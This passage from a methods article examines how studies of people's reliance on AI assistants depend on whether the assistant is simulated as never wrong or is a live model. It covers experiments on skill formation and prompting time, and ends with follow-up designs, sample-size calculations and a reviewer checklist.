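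In three of the four versions of the experiment, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. People also spent less time on each biography as they went on, which suggests that a long series of trials might itself make people careless.

To test whether long studies provoke over-reliance, Zhang and colleagues had some participants do the ten blocks in separate sessions at least an hour apart. Over-reliance was no lower in this group, and in one analysis it was higher. But participants complained about the number of sessions, so splitting up the study may not have made it less tiresome. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether long studies provoke over-reliance or people come to trust an AI as they use it.

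Studies with a never-wrong assistant have the same ambiguity. If requests for hints rise over 20 minutes, participants may have learned that the hints are reliable, or they may be tired of puzzles. Researchers should at least report requests separately for the early and late parts of the session. Using a live model would not remove this problem, because people can get tired of puzzles with any assistant.

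### Live chatbots and later performance without them

The closest live-model counterparts to the Irvine experiments are the three in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. One is the fractions experiment described earlier, in which some people could consult GPT-5 before everyone solved three problems alone. The second repeated it with more people, and the third used reading comprehension. The table shows how people did on the last three problems:

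| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions experiment | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Second fractions experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

"After using AI" covers everyone who was offered the chatbot, including some who never used it.

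The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but those with AI could get the answers from the chatbot. This rule, along with an attention check, removed 25 per cent of the control group but only 3 per cent of the AI group, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI became available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 0.42 standard deviations to 0.19 but was still statistically significant (p = 0.02). The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

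The second experiment therefore gives the better estimate of the size of the effect on fractions. But one of its three final problems had already appeared while the AI was available, so the test partly measured how well people remembered that problem.

GPT-5 should almost never have been wrong on the fraction problems, because it had the solutions. In the reading experiment, it had the texts, the question and the answer options. The paper doesn't report how often it was right in either case.

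These results point in the same direction as the price experiment, where people who had been offered cheap hints did worse once the hints were gone. But the Irvine participants became slower without becoming less accurate, while the people who had used GPT-5 solved fewer problems. Many differences between the studies could explain this. In the GPT-5 study, the chatbot was free and could give whole solutions, and participants could skip problems and were paid the same however well they did.

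How people used the chatbot may also matter. In the second fractions experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. Because people chose how to use the chatbot, these results don't show that hints are harmless. In the Irvine informativeness experiment, where the researchers assigned the kind of help at random, the smaller hints appeared to do more harm than the larger ones.

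*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied a task much closer to real work. It gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and half could also chat with an assistant based on GPT-4o. The developers who had used the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower than the others on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01). They had not finished the programs significantly faster.

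GPT-4o could write complete, correct code for both programs when asked, but Shen and Tamkin don't report the accuracy of the answers it gave during the study. They suggest that developers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes (a median of three, compared with one for those with AI) and had to fix them. If so, an assistant can reduce learning by giving correct answers, which is also a plausible explanation for the Irvine results.

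The developers could ask their assistant questions, while the Irvine participants could only press a button. The developers asked for explanations more often than for code, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. The seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent on the quiz, while the four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39 per cent. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, but the difference suggests that conversation can change what people learn from correct help.

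Access to a live model can improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which 211 people, some of whom had been given access to an assistant, took a test without AI. Access raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, though these participants, too, had chosen how to use it.

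These experiments make it more plausible that correct help can reduce learning in tasks other than logic puzzles. But none of them varied how often the model was right, so they can't show whether a model's errors would make the effect larger or smaller.

### The time it takes to ask

A help button also leaves out the work of asking for help. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this work in three experiments with 2,691 people. The tasks were simple, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. The AI was a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

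In the second experiment, one group predicted how long tasks would take with and without AI, and another group did the tasks. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task on average. The actual average saving was 7.5 seconds (86.2 with AI, 93.7 without), which was not statistically significant. On the easier half of the tasks, people took ten seconds longer with AI. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds on average across all tasks.

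People who used the chatbot reported less effort (1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36), so using it was not necessarily a mistake. It also saved a lot of time on some longer tasks, including 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review.

An experiment with a one-click button would leave out most of the time it takes to ask a chatbot for help. If clicking takes two seconds and writing a prompt takes 49, people may click for help on problems they would not bother to describe to a chatbot. They may also click less often than they would ask a chatbot, since the Irvine participants paid for each hint and chatbot users usually don't. Researchers therefore cannot use the number of clicks to predict how often people would use a real assistant.

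The third experiment suggests that using AI can lead people to use it more. People who had to do the first two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5 per cent of later tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for people who had to do the first two alone. The difference might come from habit or convenience, so a similar rise with a never-wrong assistant would not prove that people had noticed its perfect record.

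### When a real assistant is almost never wrong

In their second experiment, Yu and colleagues discarded answers that were wrong or of poor quality. These made up 2.3 per cent of the answers from people who used AI and 4.7 per cent of those from people who worked alone. People could correct the AI's mistakes or introduce their own, so the first figure is not a measure of GPT-4o's accuracy, but it suggests that the model was seldom wrong on these tasks. Newer models are more capable. For simple arithmetic or spelling, a simulated assistant that is never wrong is now a fairly realistic stand-in for a real one.

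An assistant that is never wrong would be a poor stand-in for a real one on other tasks. Marcoccia and colleagues asked a model about small visual details in films, and it was wrong almost every time, although they chose it for that reason. Researchers who want to argue that perfect accuracy is realistic should test current models on the task in their own study, with the kinds of questions users would ask.

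A small error rate matters less in a short experiment than in long-term use. If each participant asks for seven hints and errors occur independently, 93 per cent of participants will see no errors from an assistant that is 99 per cent accurate. That share falls to 70 per cent if the assistant is 95 per cent accurate, and to 21 per cent if it is 80 per cent accurate. But someone who asks a 99 per cent accurate assistant 1,000 questions in a year will receive about ten wrong answers, and one of them may change how they use it.

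### A follow-up in three steps

Suppose researchers find that easy access to hints from a never-wrong assistant slows people down later. To test whether this would happen with a real assistant, it is better to introduce the differences between the two assistants one at a time. If the researchers switched straight to a chatbot and the result changed, they would not know whether errors, conversation or the time spent typing had changed it.

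The first step is to repeat the comparison at two levels of accuracy. Researchers would randomly assign people to cheap or expensive hints, and to an assistant that is always right or one that is wrong on two preselected puzzles out of every ten. Everyone should receive the same instructions and feedback. The wrong hints should resemble mistakes that real models make on the task, because random errors may be easier to spot.

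People who ask for more hints will see more errors. This would have been a confound in the original experiment, but here it is part of the effect the researchers want to measure, because a low price would also expose users of a real assistant to more of its mistakes. They should compare the groups as assigned, including people who never asked for a hint and so never saw an error.

The second step is to add one wrong answer at the end, which takes little extra effort because the same participants can provide the data. After the unassisted test, the researchers bring the assistant back for one more puzzle and show everyone a free hint, which is correct for a random half of the participants and wrong for the rest. They then compare how many people in each half place the object in the position given in the hint.

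With 100 people in each half, each percentage would be accurate to within about ten points. The wrong hint has to come after the unassisted test so it cannot affect what people learned. This step shows how people respond to a first mistake after a flawless run, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but not how they would use an assistant they already knew to be unreliable.

The third step is to use a live model, at first behind the same button and with instructions to reveal only one position. If the result holds, the researchers can replace the button with a chat window. They could also borrow a technique from the fractions experiments and give the model the correct solution for a random half of participants. On a task the model often gets wrong, this would vary its accuracy without changing the conversation much.

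The researchers should save every answer the model gives and have two people score them without knowing which group each came from. They should report the model's version, its instructions, and how often it was right in each group. They should not exclude participants who received wrong answers, because what people asked may have affected whether the answers were right.

Researchers also need to check that the control group isn't secretly using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the control group used it anyway, and about 25 per cent did in the second, despite stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

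### How many people the follow-up needs

The first step is expensive because it measures a change in an effect. The table assumes equal groups, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the stated size:

| What the researchers want to detect | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| An effect of 0.4 standard deviations | About 200 |
| A change of 0.4 in that effect when accuracy falls | About 800 |
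| A change of 0.2 in that effect when accuracy falls | About 3,200 |

For a single effect, the number of people in each of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² = 98

To measure a change in an effect, researchers have to estimate the effect separately in each half of their participants and subtract one estimate from the other. Halving the sample doubles the variance of each estimate, and the subtraction doubles it again, so they need four times as many participants to get the same precision. Detecting a change half as large multiplies that number by four again.

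If the effect is 0.4 with a perfect assistant and disappears with a fallible one, 800 people are enough to detect the change. If the effect only falls to 0.2, the study needs 3,200 people. Wu and colleagues paid each participant $9 before bonuses, so at that rate the two studies would cost $7,200 and $28,800, plus any recruitment fees. Their experiment analysed 124 people in three groups, far too few to test such a change.

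An unassisted test at the start can reduce the number of people needed. If scores on the first and last tests have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first removes 36 per cent of the variance in the last, and the researchers need about 510 people instead of 800. This works only if the first test is long enough to measure skill well.

Researchers who can afford only 200 more people should run all of them at the lower accuracy. They could then learn whether an effect of about 0.4 exists with a fallible assistant, though not whether it differs from the original effect. If they instead ran 100 people with each assistant and found a significant effect only with the perfect one, they could not conclude that errors removed the effect, because they would not have tested the difference between the two effects.

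### What researchers can calculate without new data

For some outcomes, researchers can work out how much an assistant's errors could matter before running a study. Suppose people accept 90 per cent of the advice from a never-wrong assistant in a task with two options. If they still accepted 90 per cent of the correct advice from an assistant that is 85 per cent accurate, they would get 76.5 per cent of all questions right that way (0.85 × 0.9). On the 15 per cent of questions with wrong advice, they might accept all of it or reject all of it, so their final accuracy would be between 76.5 and 91.5 per cent.

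The range depends on the assistant's accuracy:

| Assistant's accuracy | If people accept all wrong advice | If they accept 90% of it | If they reject all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.5% | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| 85% | 76.5% | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| 70% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 93.0% |

The middle column describes people who cannot tell right advice from wrong and accept both equally often. If people are any better than that at judging advice, their accuracy lies between the middle and right-hand columns.

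These figures are most useful alongside the accuracy of a control group. If people working alone get 70 per cent right, an assistant that is 85 per cent accurate would help them even if they accepted all its wrong advice. If they get 85 per cent right alone, the assistant could help or harm them, and the researchers need an experiment in which it makes errors to find out which.

The calculation assumes that people accept right advice just as often when the assistant makes errors. If errors make people suspicious and they accept only 80 per cent of right advice, the range for the 85 per cent accurate assistant falls to between 68 and 83 per cent. With more than two options, people can also reject wrong advice and still choose a wrong answer, so they may be unable to reach the upper limit.

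Scores from a study with a never-wrong assistant don't give a similar range for learning, because they set no limit on how much an assistant's errors could reduce or increase learning.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can use these questions to judge a study with a never-wrong assistant:

1. Do the abstract and methods say that the assistant was simulated and always right? The abstract for the price experiment mentions neither.
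2. Could the researchers have answered their question with an assistant that made the same errors for everyone? If so, why did they choose perfect accuracy?
3. What did participants hear about accuracy, could they check the answers, and did anyone ask how accurate they thought the assistant was before they first used it?
4. Does the paper mark over-reliance and discernment as "not applicable", or does it report a misleading zero?
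5. Do the causal claims rest on what the researchers assigned at random, or on how much help people chose to use?
6. Did the same exclusion rules apply to people with and without the assistant?
7. If the paper makes claims about learning, did everyone take an unassisted test, and was there a control group that never had help?
8. Did the researchers look for changes over the session that might come from tiredness or growing trust?
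9. If the paper says that the result holds for real assistants, did the researchers test it with errors or a live model, and did they have enough people to detect a change?
10. Did participants learn afterwards that the assistant was a script, and that real ones make mistakes?

Question 5 matters most for conclusions about cause, and question 9 for advice to designers. A study can fail question 9 and still be sound if its conclusions are only about correct help.

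### A model limitation statement

Authors often write that they used a simulated assistant and that future work should vary its accuracy. This is true but doesn't tell readers which conclusions depend on the assistant being right. A statement for an experiment like the one on price could read:

> The assistant was a script that gave only correct hints. We did not tell participants this, but they could check each hint against the solution, which they saw after every puzzle. Our results concern how the price of correct hints affected people's requests and their later performance without help. We could not observe whether participants would have noticed a wrong hint, followed it or changed how they used the assistant afterwards, so we draw no conclusions about over-reliance. If the assistant made mistakes, the effect of price on learning could be larger, smaller or absent. Participants also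 requested hints with one click and paid for each one, so the number of requests is not an estimate of how often people would use a free chatbot.
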